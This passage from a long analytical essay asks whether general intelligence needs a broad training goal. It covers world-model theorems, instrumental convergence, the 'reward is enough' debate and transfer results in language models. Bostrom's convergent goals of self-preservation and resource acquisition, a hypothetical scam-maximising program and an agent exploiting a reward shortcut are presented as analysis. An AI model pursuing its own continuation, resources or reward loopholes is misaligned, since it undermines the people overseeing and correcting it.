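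The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose the town's bridge lets the robot across on 70% of its attempts, at random. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure could give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Sound the horn, then try the bridge ten times and get across at most $k$ times.
- Flash the lights, then try the bridge ten times and get across more than $k$ times.

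The robot cannot influence the bridge, so it should choose the alternative that is more likely to come true. When $k = 6$, the horn's alternative has a 0.35 chance and the lights' alternative has a 0.65 chance, so the robot should flash its lights. When $k = 7$, the chances are 0.62 for the horn and 0.38 for the lights, so it should sound its horn. The experimenter sees the choice switch at 7 and estimates the bridge's probability as 7/10.

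An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With $\delta = 0.1$, the robot cannot choose an alternative whose chance is less than 90% of the other's, so it still has to switch at 7. With $\delta = 0.5$, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

In general, let $N$ be the number of attempts, $P$ the true probability and $k^*$ the value of $k$ at which the choice switches. The limit on failures implies that getting at least $k^*$ successes and getting at most $k^*$ successes each have a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance of a result at least $t$ standard deviations above the average is at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same is true below the average. Combining the two gives $t^2 \le 1/(1-\delta)$. The standard deviation of the number of successes is $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$, so $k^*$ is within $\sqrt{NP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$ of the expected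 number, $NP$. Dividing by $N$ gives the error in the estimate $\hat{P} = k^*/N$. Since a goal with $N$ attempts has depth $n = 2N+1$, the error is

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with $P = 0.5$, the largest possible error is:

| Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
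| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.071 |

The depth of an agent's goals affects how accurate its model must be more than its reliability does. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible at goals of depth 1,001 must have about as accurate a model as one that does 90% as well as possible at depth 101. Even then, the model may miss rare events. If an event has probability $P = 0.01$, the error bound for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than $P$, so the agent could act as though the event never happened.

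Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, even if its designers never gave it a separate part for one. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because the world is its own best model.

The proof doesn't require the agent to be competent at every possible goal. Estimating one transition probability takes only about as many either-or goals as there are attempts, though each transition needs a new set of goals. In the ten-feature town, a robot competent only at goals about the bridge and the rain would reveal how those two features behave but nothing about the library. The theorem is therefore consistent with value equivalence, which also links how much an agent must know to how varied its goals are.

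Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that learned only simple either-or tasks could contain all the information it needs for tasks that never earned it any reward, which goes against premise 2. Their reason is that an accurate set of transition probabilities is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal in that environment. The theorem does not show that the agent could use this information. As they acknowledge, they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem.

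### Goals that end after one step

The theorem's bound is uninformative when $n = 1$, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result about myopic agents, whose goals have to come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for all these goals, its policy does not narrow down any transition probability.

A myopic agent only has to know which action is best. If turning left gives the robot a better chance of reaching the market in one step than turning right, it should turn left whether the two chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effect. Any policy is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability. With longer goals, the experimenter can make the agent compare the result of repeating one action many times with a chosen threshold, so its choices depend on the size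 of the probability.

A short horizon removes the need for a model when the goal scores actions, but not when it scores predictions. GPT-3's training objective, for example, concerned only the next word, but GPT-3 had to output a probability for each possible next word, not just choose the most likely one. Suppose that "bridge" comes next 70% of the time in some context and GPT-3 gives it probability $q$. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the average loss is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q = 0.7$. The loss therefore rewards getting the probability itself right.

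### An experiment with small agents

Richens and colleagues also tested whether they could recover a world model from actual agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained the agents on records of random actions between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then recovered the transition probabilities with a simplified version of the either-or method, which used only the agents' choices.

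With 500 steps of experience and goals up to depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171. With 10,000 steps and goals up to depth 200 or more, it was 0.031. Most of the improvement came from the agents' experience, which makes sense because harder goals can reveal what an agent has learned but cannot add to it. For agents with 500 steps, increasing the maximum depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. Keeping the maximum depth at 10 and increasing experience to 10,000 steps reduced it to 0.066.

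The agents also broke the theorem's assumption that the failure rate is limited for every goal, since all of them failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the greatest depth at which the agents' average failure rate stayed below 4%. This is encouraging for applying the result to real systems, which are also bound to fail completely at some goals.

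However, these agents already planned with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour alone when the agent has one. It doesn't test the more surprising part of the theorem, that agents built without a separate world model must have learned one anyway.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always acts the same way in the same circumstances and can see the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

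An agent that sometimes chooses at random reveals less, because the experimenter must rely on how often it picks each alternative. Cifuentes's proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every either-or goal would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference between them is large enough. The bound on the error still falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it is looser. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 101, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never acts at random.

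More surprisingly, an agent that is competent at these goals must have the transition probabilities even if the states are hidden and all look the same to it. Cifuentes explains this by what the either-or goals require. The robot could wander at random until it happened to have tried the bridge ten times, without knowing where it was, and it might even achieve the goal without finding out. The only decision that matters is its first, between the horn and the lights, and for that it needs to know how likely it is to get across.

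This depends on describing the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. The proof might also fail for a goal that rewarded speed, since wandering at random would no longer be an optimal way to reach the bridge. The hidden-state theorem is correct, but it seems less informative about ordinary agents than its title suggests, because we usually give them goals involving things they can detect, and we usually care how long they take.

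Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal about ten attempts, written out in full, lists over a thousand possible sequences of successes and failures, while the simpler goals list only two, such as getting across three times in a row or failing once. If $P = 0.7$, an optimal robot prefers three successes in a row, which have a chance of 0.34, to a single failure, which has a chance of 0.30. It prefers a single failure to four successes in a row, which have a chance of only 0.24. An experimenter who saw both choices could infer that $P$ lies between 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't choose at random, the error with such goals falls in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. So an agent can have to contain a model of its environment even if there are many things it can't do competently.

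### From knowledge to general intelligence

These theorems describe what a competent agent must contain, regardless of how it became competent. They don't show how an agent learns or what goal it had while learning.

In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) hypothesizes but does not prove that the smallest agent able to learn a set of goals efficiently gets larger as the set expands to goals that need new information. Such an agent must start with some information about its environment, which only a slow process of trial and error like evolution can supply. In one rough calculation, a billion agents evolving together would need about 170 million years to produce one that could learn what an average person learns in 25 years. This figure depends heavily on assumed numbers, such as 400 million bits for the size of the agent. If the general idea is right, some of an agent's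 ability to learn could come from whatever shaped its starting point rather than from the goal it learns under.

An agent can also know its environment without being generally intelligent. The rules of chess are a perfect model of how the pieces move, and a beginner can learn them in an afternoon, but learning to play well takes years. The theorems measure how much information an agent has and don't measure how hard it is to turn that information into good decisions.

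They also concern one environment that never changes, while general intelligence includes learning to deal with new ones. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the aim for a generalist agent as a high average reward across many environments and tasks. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals, by combining their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt. Suppose a shop's lights and its sign always change together. A robot can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the lights control the sign or the sign controls the lights. If an electrician then cuts the wire between them, the robot needs to know which controlled the other. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned what causes what.

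The size requirement concerns a learner with one final goal, but Richens and colleagues recover a model by giving an agent many different goals and comparing its choices. This is the largest gap between the theorems and the requirement. If an agent accepts only one goal, there are no choices to compare across goals, and value equivalence means the agent can ignore anything that doesn't affect that goal. The theorems could still apply if the agent's final goal led it to pursue many different subgoals and it became competent at them.

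## Small goals that are hard to achieve

The main objection to premise 3, that a narrow goal rewards only narrow abilities, is that a goal can be easy to state but very hard to achieve. Suppose a program's only goal is to get as much money out of people as possible. It might begin with pop-up messages announcing a prize. A few people would pay, but most would soon recognise the trick, and banks would start blocking the payments. To keep earning more, the program would have to write convincingly, tell cautious people from careless ones, understand banking and the law, and perhaps invent products that people want to buy. It would be competing against the general intelligence of everyone who wants to keep their money, so almost any human ability might help.

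The example only works if the program keeps learning. If its developers stopped training it after the pop-ups, it would be good only at pop-ups.

### A hundred paperclips, or as many as possible

The ability a goal requires depends partly on whether the agent can ever finish. Someone with wire and pliers can make 100 paperclips in an afternoon. An agent that wants to make as many as possible will run out of wire and need steel, then ore, then energy, and at each stage it will need people to cooperate or a way to manage without them.

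Bostrom points out that a fixed target doesn't always limit what an agent does. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips cannot be completely certain, once it has made them, that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it maximises its chance of success and loses nothing by using resources, it will check again, and then acquire more resources for further checks. A satisficing agent, which accepts any result that is good enough, would stop.

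However, Bostrom is describing an agent that is already very capable, and one that is still learning would gain little from those extra checks. If one check raises the chance of 32 good paperclips from 99.9% to 99.99%, and a second raises it to 99.999%, a trainer comparing runs with and without the first check would need about 1,400 runs of each before the difference was as large as its standard error, and about 14,000 of each for the second. Each further tenfold cut in failures takes ten times as many runs to detect, so a learner that already achieves a fixed goal reliably has almost nothing more to learn from it, even if a perfect maximiser would never stop checking.

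### From one goal to many subgoals

Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. He discusses five such goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. For example, more energy and computers could help both an agent trying to make paperclips and one trying to calculate digits of pi.

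Improving one's own thinking matters most to whether the final goal must be large, since it would give an agent with almost any goal a reason to become more intelligent. But Bostrom says the useful abilities depend on the agent's goal and situation, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt, which stops needing its intelligence once its larva finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to value better thinking very highly at least when its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

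The theorems about world models concern agents that can achieve many goals, but instrumental convergence might make them apply to a learner with one final goal. A paperclip maximiser may have to open a mine, negotiate a price for electricity and repair a furnace. Each one has its own standard of success and depends on different features of the world, so the subgoals' value functions are largely independent. Doing several in order also gives the agent goals of some depth.

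But a long list of subgoals is not enough if nothing around the factory ever changes. The agent could then learn one long routine and repeat it, without being able to do any part of it in a different order or for a different purpose. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that can succeed at whichever goals an experimenter picks. A single final goal produces an agent like that only if circumstances keep changing, so that it has to repair the furnace one week and find a new supplier the next. Even then, the agent becomes competent only at the kinds of subgoal that come up.

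Bostrom gives reasons and examples to show that each instrumental goal is useful. Other writers have tried to prove similar claims mathematically, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such proofs and applies them to two models, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The objection to premise 3 also needs two claims that instrumental convergence doesn't supply: that the useful subgoals are varied enough to add up to general intelligence, and that a learner will discover them. Bostrom concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. This explains why an intelligent agent would want more ability, but not how an agent that isn't yet intelligent would gain it.

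### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the most ambitious version of the objection in *Reward is enough*. They suggest that perception, language, social intelligence and even general intelligence can arise because they help an agent get more reward. A squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because minimising its hunger already requires it to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead possible thieves about them.

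Silver and colleagues credit these abilities to the richness of the environment, not to anything special about the reward. Their example is an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it may need to classify pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, quarry new ones or build a company that collects pebbles. They expect many rewards to lead to similar abilities, so the choice of reward might not matter much.

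If they are right, whether a goal is large depends on the environment. Collecting pebbles would take hardly any intelligence in a sealed room with ten pebbles. A defender of the size requirement could reply that collecting pebbles across a whole planet is a large goal, because so much of the world can affect success. But then the requirement would place almost no limit on what the goal is about, and a pebble collector would satisfy it as easily as a machine devoted to human welfare.

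Rich environments also contain shortcuts. An agent that gets a point each time it picks up a pebble might do best by dropping and picking up the same one over and over, which takes no understanding of tides or people. So the complexity of the world helps only if the agent has to deal with it to get the reward. Small differences in how developers define the reward can decide whether it does, so the choice of reward matters more than Silver and colleagues suggest.

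They also separate what a successful agent could do from whether an agent could learn to do it. Their hypothesis concerns agents that are already good at maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has discovered. They further conjecture that trial-and-error learning would produce such agents in practice, but they don't guarantee that it would take a reasonable amount of experience, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which it fails. They argue that a rich enough stream of experience may require an agent to achieve a wide variety of subgoals, and conclude that maximising reward should therefore be enough to produce general intelligence, which is a stronger claim than that "may" supports.

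Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward signal was a win or loss at the end of each game. It learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go without a separate objective for any of them, and the same method produced a different set of abilities in chess. They acknowledge that Go and chess are far narrower environments than the natural world.

### Replies to the hypothesis

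TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost meaninglessly vague, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism seems fair for general intelligence. If an agent stayed narrow, a supporter could always say its environment wasn't rich enough or its algorithm wasn't powerful enough, and the hypothesis provides no independent way to measure either. The criticism is less fair to the examples from games, which do show one reward producing several abilities. Lecture slides from McGill University call the paper a thought experiment, which seems reasonable. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the hypothesis more broadly, arguing that maximising reward doesn't explain knowledge, learning, language or most of the other abilities on the list.

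Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward matters but deny that one number can represent it. Suppose the delivery robot has three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the first or second route always gets at least 5 and the third always gets 4, so no choice of weights will make the robot take the third. Rewarding the lower of the two scores would, so the example counts against weighted averages but not against every single-number reward. Vamplew and colleagues add, however, that some preferences, such as putting safety strictly before speed, cannot be expressed as one number.

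Their point about new tasks bears more directly on general intelligence. An agent that has only ever seen its total reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes significantly, whereas one that learns about speed and safety separately can adapt almost immediately when their importance changes. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent already learns to generalise in a single environment, since an animal keeps meeting new trees, injuries and droughts. This explains how an agent could learn to handle new situations, but it doesn't fully explain how it could handle new goals, because the animal's reward stays the same.

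Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and some use of language. They also note that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, and warn that unrestricted maximisation is dangerous even if it produces complex intelligence. This danger is a reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't show that a small goal couldn't make an agent intelligent.

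Silver and Sutton, two of the original authors, returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They still think that a single simple reward "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence", but they acknowledge that it doesn't seem to suit an AI that people can direct towards whatever they want. They propose a reward that adapts to the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the system could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and for someone who wants to learn Spanish, it could use exam results. The user's satisfaction would then help to correct the choice of signals. Silver and Sutton add that one could still regard user feedback as a single overall reward, with the other signals serving it, so they have not abandoned the original hypothesis.

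They also concede that agents trained on one precisely defined reward in a simulation did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world, and that systems trained on human text became much broader. They attribute the narrowness to the simulations and think that experience of the real world will overcome it. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing the idea. It aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge from its own experience, with no pre-training, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from Sequoia, an investment firm backing the company. The announcement is evidence of what the company plans to do, but not that the plan will work.

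### What the best policy needs and what training can find

A better reply for a defender of the size requirement is that a goal may require an ability without giving a learner any way to acquire it. Suppose the pebble collector could open a quarry by making twenty yes/no choices, and only one combination works. If the reward comes only when the quarry opens, a random attempt has a 1 in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ chance of success. If something confirms each correct choice as the agent makes it, random guessing takes two guesses per choice on average, or about 40 for all twenty.

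Feedback could also come after every few choices. If it confirms blocks of $b$ choices, a block takes $2^b$ attempts on average, with $b$ guesses in each attempt. There are $20/b$ blocks, so the expected number of guesses is $20 \times 2^b$:

| When the agent gets feedback | Average number of yes/no guesses |
|---|---|
| After every choice | 40 |
| After every 5 choices | 640 |
| After every 10 choices | 20,480 |
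| Only after all 20 | 20,971,520 |

These figures assume that the agent keeps each block it has completed but does not remember its failures. If it remembered them, the first figure would fall to 30 and the last would roughly halve. The rows differ only in the feedback the agent receives. In every row, the goal is to open the quarry and the best policy is to make the same twenty choices.

Gradient ascent has the same difficulty. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent gets choice $i$ right, starting at one half. With one point for opening the quarry, the expected reward is the product of all twenty probabilities, and its slope with respect to any one of them starts at $(1/2)^{19}$, or 1/524,288. With one point for each correct choice, the expected reward is the sum of the probabilities, and the slope is 1. When only opening the quarry earns a point, nearly every attempt earns nothing,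 so a real learner would have to detect that tiny slope from a handful of successes.

A better starting point can make up for missing feedback. If the agent already gets each choice right 90% of the time, it opens the quarry in $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its attempts. It can then learn from a reward that would have been almost useless to a beginner. AlphaProof, a mathematical program that Silver and Sutton describe, first learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more through trial and error.

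AlphaZero, an apparent counterexample, could learn from scratch with no reward until the end of a long game because it played against itself. When both sides play badly, one of them usually still wins, so even its first games of Go gave it wins and losses to learn from. As it improved, its opponent improved too, so the next level of difficulty was always within reach. If it had started against a world champion, it might have lost every game and learned nothing. The public might provide the money-making program with a similar series of opponents, careless people at first and more cautious ones later.

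Silver and colleagues recognise the problem. They say that learning from very long experience is impossible without intermediate feedback, and they suggest several ways for an agent to get more feedback. It can learn a value function, which makes a promising position rewarding before the final result arrives. But in the quarry example, a value function learned only from the reward cannot distinguish good choices from bad ones until the agent has succeeded at least once. The agent could also learn to predict its observations or watch other agents. Both would help before the first success, but the agent would be learning from something other than reward for its final goal, contrary to premise 1.

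Agents might also create rewards for themselves. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of taste, which rewards an animal immediately for eating food whose benefits come later. In Sutton's Oak architecture, as Uzwyshyn describes it, an agent picks out features of its experience and sets itself subtasks based on them. Either method can break a long task into shorter ones. But a learner starting from nothing still needs a source of useful intermediate rewards, and for taste that source was a long period of evolution.

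Developers often supply the missing feedback themselves. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) concerns agents that search for information before answering a question. In training, each agent makes several attempts, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. If five attempts all fail, their scores are equal, so the agent learns nothing from them. The paper therefore adds a bonus for progress in retrieving information, worth at most a quarter as much as a perfect answer. Suppose three failed attempts make no progress, and the other two score 0.4 and 0.8 for progress. Their bonuses are 0.1 and 0.2, the group's average is 0.06, and training favours the two attempts that made progress. Because the bonus is small, a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. The method works only if the developers have correctly identified what counts as progress.

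### A requirement about learnable steps

Premise 3 seems to be false in its original form, because a goal that is short to state and concerns a single trivial thing can reward many abilities if the environment makes them useful. A weaker version of the size requirement still holds: a learner becomes generally intelligent only if its training offers a series of learnable steps from its starting point to general ability. The learner has to be likely enough to come across each step, and each step has to improve the learning signal enough to affect what it learns.

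This is another reason an AI can learn more from "as many as possible" than from "exactly 100". The first goal has no end point, and it can also reward each additional paperclip, while 99 may count as a failure if the reward is for reaching 100. But graded rewards don't guarantee that the steps lead to general ability. The money-making program might keep improving its scams and never learn to design a product, because learning this would mean earning less for a while.

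The weaker requirement has some practical content, though it may sound close to a truism that an agent can learn only what its training makes learnable. Developers can measure how often early attempts earn any reward and whether partial successes score higher than complete failures. Under this requirement, a machine's general intelligence would be evidence that its training contained suitable steps, but those steps could have come from its opponents, its environment or its developers, and its final goal might still have been to collect pebbles. A company training an agent on a trivial goal therefore couldn't assume that the agent would stay narrow. It would have to look at what the environment makes useful and which partial successes the training rewards.

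## What narrow and broad training have produced

In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter argued that a program would need general intelligence to win at chess. The most successful chess programs instead searched a tree of possible moves and replies (Roitblat, 2025, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*). That method requires no understanding of anything outside chess.

This history shows how hard it is to tell whether a goal is large enough to require general intelligence, because winning at chess once seemed to be such a goal. How much intelligence a goal requires depends on what methods exist, but people tend to judge it by how they would pursue the goal themselves.

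Roitblat adds that we can't tell from a program's success what method it used. Suppose someone cuts two red corners off a checkerboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. One program could try every arrangement and find that none works. Another could use the fact that each domino covers one red and one black square, while the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. Both programs get the right answer, but on a larger board the first would have to search again, while the second could answer immediately.

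### Go programs and shortcuts

Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves became stronger than any person, but they did not fully master even that one game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, one of the best of these programs. The opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

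One possible explanation supports premise 2, that a learner acquires only the abilities its signal rewards. A program that plays against itself practises only the positions that arise in its own games. If neither side ever sets a certain kind of trap, neither is rewarded for learning to avoid it. But lack of practice may not fully explain the failure, because Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

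François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, made a general argument about shortcuts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers choose a task and optimise a system for its score.
2. Anything that raises the score counts, whether or not it would help with other tasks.
3. Two ways of raising it require little general ability. Developers can build their own knowledge of the task into the system, or they can give it an enormous amount of practice.
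4. A high score on a fixed task is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, unless the task is to learn new tasks.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University that shows how much built-in knowledge can affect performance. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 played small computer games through a harness, software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. With a hand-built harness, it scored 97.1% in an environment its builders already knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

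Chollet's argument gives some support to premise 3, that a narrow goal rewards only narrow abilities, even when the goal is hard. A hard task can still have shortcuts. But the argument is about what optimisation tends to do, so it doesn't prove that every single-task learner will find one.

### Many goals in one simulated world

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind took the opposite approach in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). They built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that can generate a vast number of games. Each game combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near the black pyramid". The agent is goal-conditioned, and in training it earned a point at every moment the goal was satisfied. It played about 700,000 different games.

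Most possible games were too hard or too easy for the agent to learn much from. The training process therefore kept only those where the agent reliably did better than random actions but didn't yet score highly. As the agent improved, the selection moved towards games with stronger opponents and goals that required more changes to the world. In one experiment, removing this selection reduced performance by about 65%. This fits the weaker version of the size requirement, which is that training needs a series of learnable steps.

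The first agents also had to learn to explore, so for two generations they were rewarded for making a goal true, then false, then true again, which encouraged them to keep changing things. Agents that trained from scratch without this reward or the selection of tasks learned nothing useful. Later generations imitated the best earlier agent for a while and then trained on the ordinary reward. So the training objective changed partway through, and what the agents learned under the first objective was useful under the second.

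The fifth-generation agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could do. That is a low bar, but the tasks varied widely and included hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in training. In one world without ramps, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against a higher floor, then froze the slab and walked up it. In other worlds, it fell into a chasm that it should have bridged, failed to build several ramps in a row, and couldn't lead another player to a chosen spot.

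After about 30 minutes of further training on particular tasks, the broadly trained agent averaged 77% of an upper limit on the possible score, up from 39%. A new agent given the same 30 minutes of training averaged 9% and failed completely on most of the tasks. The broadly trained agent could even learn to lead the other player to the right place.

Stooke and colleagues also tested what happens if the goal changes during an episode. They took 500 tasks with simple goals and made each episode 50% longer than usual, changing the agent's goal a third of the way through. They compared its score on the second goal with its score when they also wiped its short-term memory at the moment of the change, as if a new episode were starting. The two scores were almost the same, although the agent's goal had never changed within an episode during training.

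The agent could therefore use its abilities for a new goal without further learning. But both goals came from the space of goals it had trained on, each consisted of one condition, and the other players did nothing. The test changed only the goal that the agent received as an input. Its training objective had always been to do well on whichever goal it received, so the test doesn't show what would happen to an agent that had learned under only one goal.

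The agent's internal representations were also selective. Stooke and colleagues could detect in them whether the agent was holding something and whether it was satisfying its goal. When a goal offered several alternatives, they found no sign that the agent tracked all the conditions of the alternatives it wasn't pursuing. This is consistent with premise 2 and with value equivalence, since an agent can ignore what doesn't affect its present plan. The result is weaker evidence that the information was absent, because their method might have missed it.

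XLand supports the size requirement if "large" means covering many different tasks. But the agent became general only within the space of tasks that XLand's designers had made. The objects came in only four shapes and three colours, and nothing in the training would have taught the agent to read or do arithmetic.

More recent multi-task training often starts from a language model. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with four billion parameters on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters. On new instances of those games, the model's average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training took 100 updates and about 100,000 episodes of at most 512 steps each, or at most 52 million steps in total. The early XLand agents needed billions of steps. The comparison is rough because the games are different, but it suggests that a system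 may gain a lot from what it learned in earlier training.

### What predicting text produced

Training a system to predict text covers far more tasks than XLand, and nobody has to design them one by one. A system can better predict the words in chess records, proofs, recipes and court judgments if it knows something about their subjects. Any knowledge that helps it predict some text lowers the loss a little, so the objective rewards knowledge of almost anything people write about.

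The resulting abilities appear before developers train a model further for a particular use. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a model at this stage, Qwen3-14B-Base. It solved 60% of a set of competition maths problems, 43% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 30% of a set of programming tasks. Five years earlier, GPT-3 had struggled with arithmetic. The newer model still did poorly on some tests, including planning (11%) and answering questions in a conversation (10%).

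The LessWrong author who contrasted type 1 and type 2 systems thought type 2, which learn a world model without a central task, were more likely to lead to general intelligence. That prediction has held up fairly well, since the broadest systems of 2026 began by predicting text. But the two types have been easy to combine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the company's latest model to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict, along with reinforcement learning and alignment work. Reinforcement learning trains a model on reward, the method the author associated with type 1.

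The author's argument about control has held up less well. It was that developers couldn't build a desired behaviour into such a system before or after training. Developers now reward the behaviour they want after pretraining, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters without anyone having to understand them. The author's word "pressures" still fits, because this training makes the behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Whether a system that only predicts text has a final goal is a separate question.

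Roitblat objects that people do most of the work in such systems. They choose the training data, the design and the problems, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. He predicted that language models could repeat insights people had already published but couldn't solve problems that required a new one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If this is correct, Roitblat's prediction failed within about a year. But he still has a point that the breadth comes from people. Predicting text is a large objective because people have written about so many things.

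### Training on one subject and testing on another

Premise 2 implies that training on maths alone should improve only maths and whatever maths requires. Huan and colleagues tested this with two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base that learned from the same maths problems. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The other learned by imitating the written solutions of a stronger model. Average scores, in per cent, were:

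| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, instructions and other tasks | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The paper prints 60.0 for the middle figure in the second row, but the four scores behind it average 51.0. About two thirds of the gain in that row comes from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. A model that learned by imitation reached 68.6% on the same test, so the original model may have failed for a simple reason, such as the form of its answers. The average of the other three tests rose from 36.6% to 46.2%, which is still a considerable gain from training on maths alone.

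Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models that were good at maths. Most had failed to carry their gains over to other subjects, but those trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation.

A second large study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models before and after this training. On average, accuracy rose 2.9 percentage points in the domains the training covered and fell 3.2 points in others. Results outside the trained domains varied widely, with one model losing 28 points and another gaining 24.

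They then trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one in maths, one in code and one in knowledge-based subjects such as science. None improved significantly outside its own domain, and the maths and code copies got significantly worse outside theirs. When they repeated the maths training with a different starting model, it gained 6.5 points in maths and a small but statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere.

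The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hu and colleagues found that maths and code usually helped each other, and that neither helped with questions about law, finance and medicine. In Huan and colleagues' reasoning tests, the smallest gain was on medical exam questions, from 37.6% to 40.2%. The starting models also differed. Hu and colleagues mostly used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so it may have had less left to gain.

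Other studies find that transfer depends on the subject. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on maths damages other skills less than imitation does, but adds little to them. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), maths, code and science improved after training on other domains, while logic puzzles, simulation and tables mostly needed their own training. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning brought out deep knowledge the model already had of the first three subjects. Transfer between tasks in the same subject is more reliable. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice on some algebra tasks improved performance on others by 11.7%.

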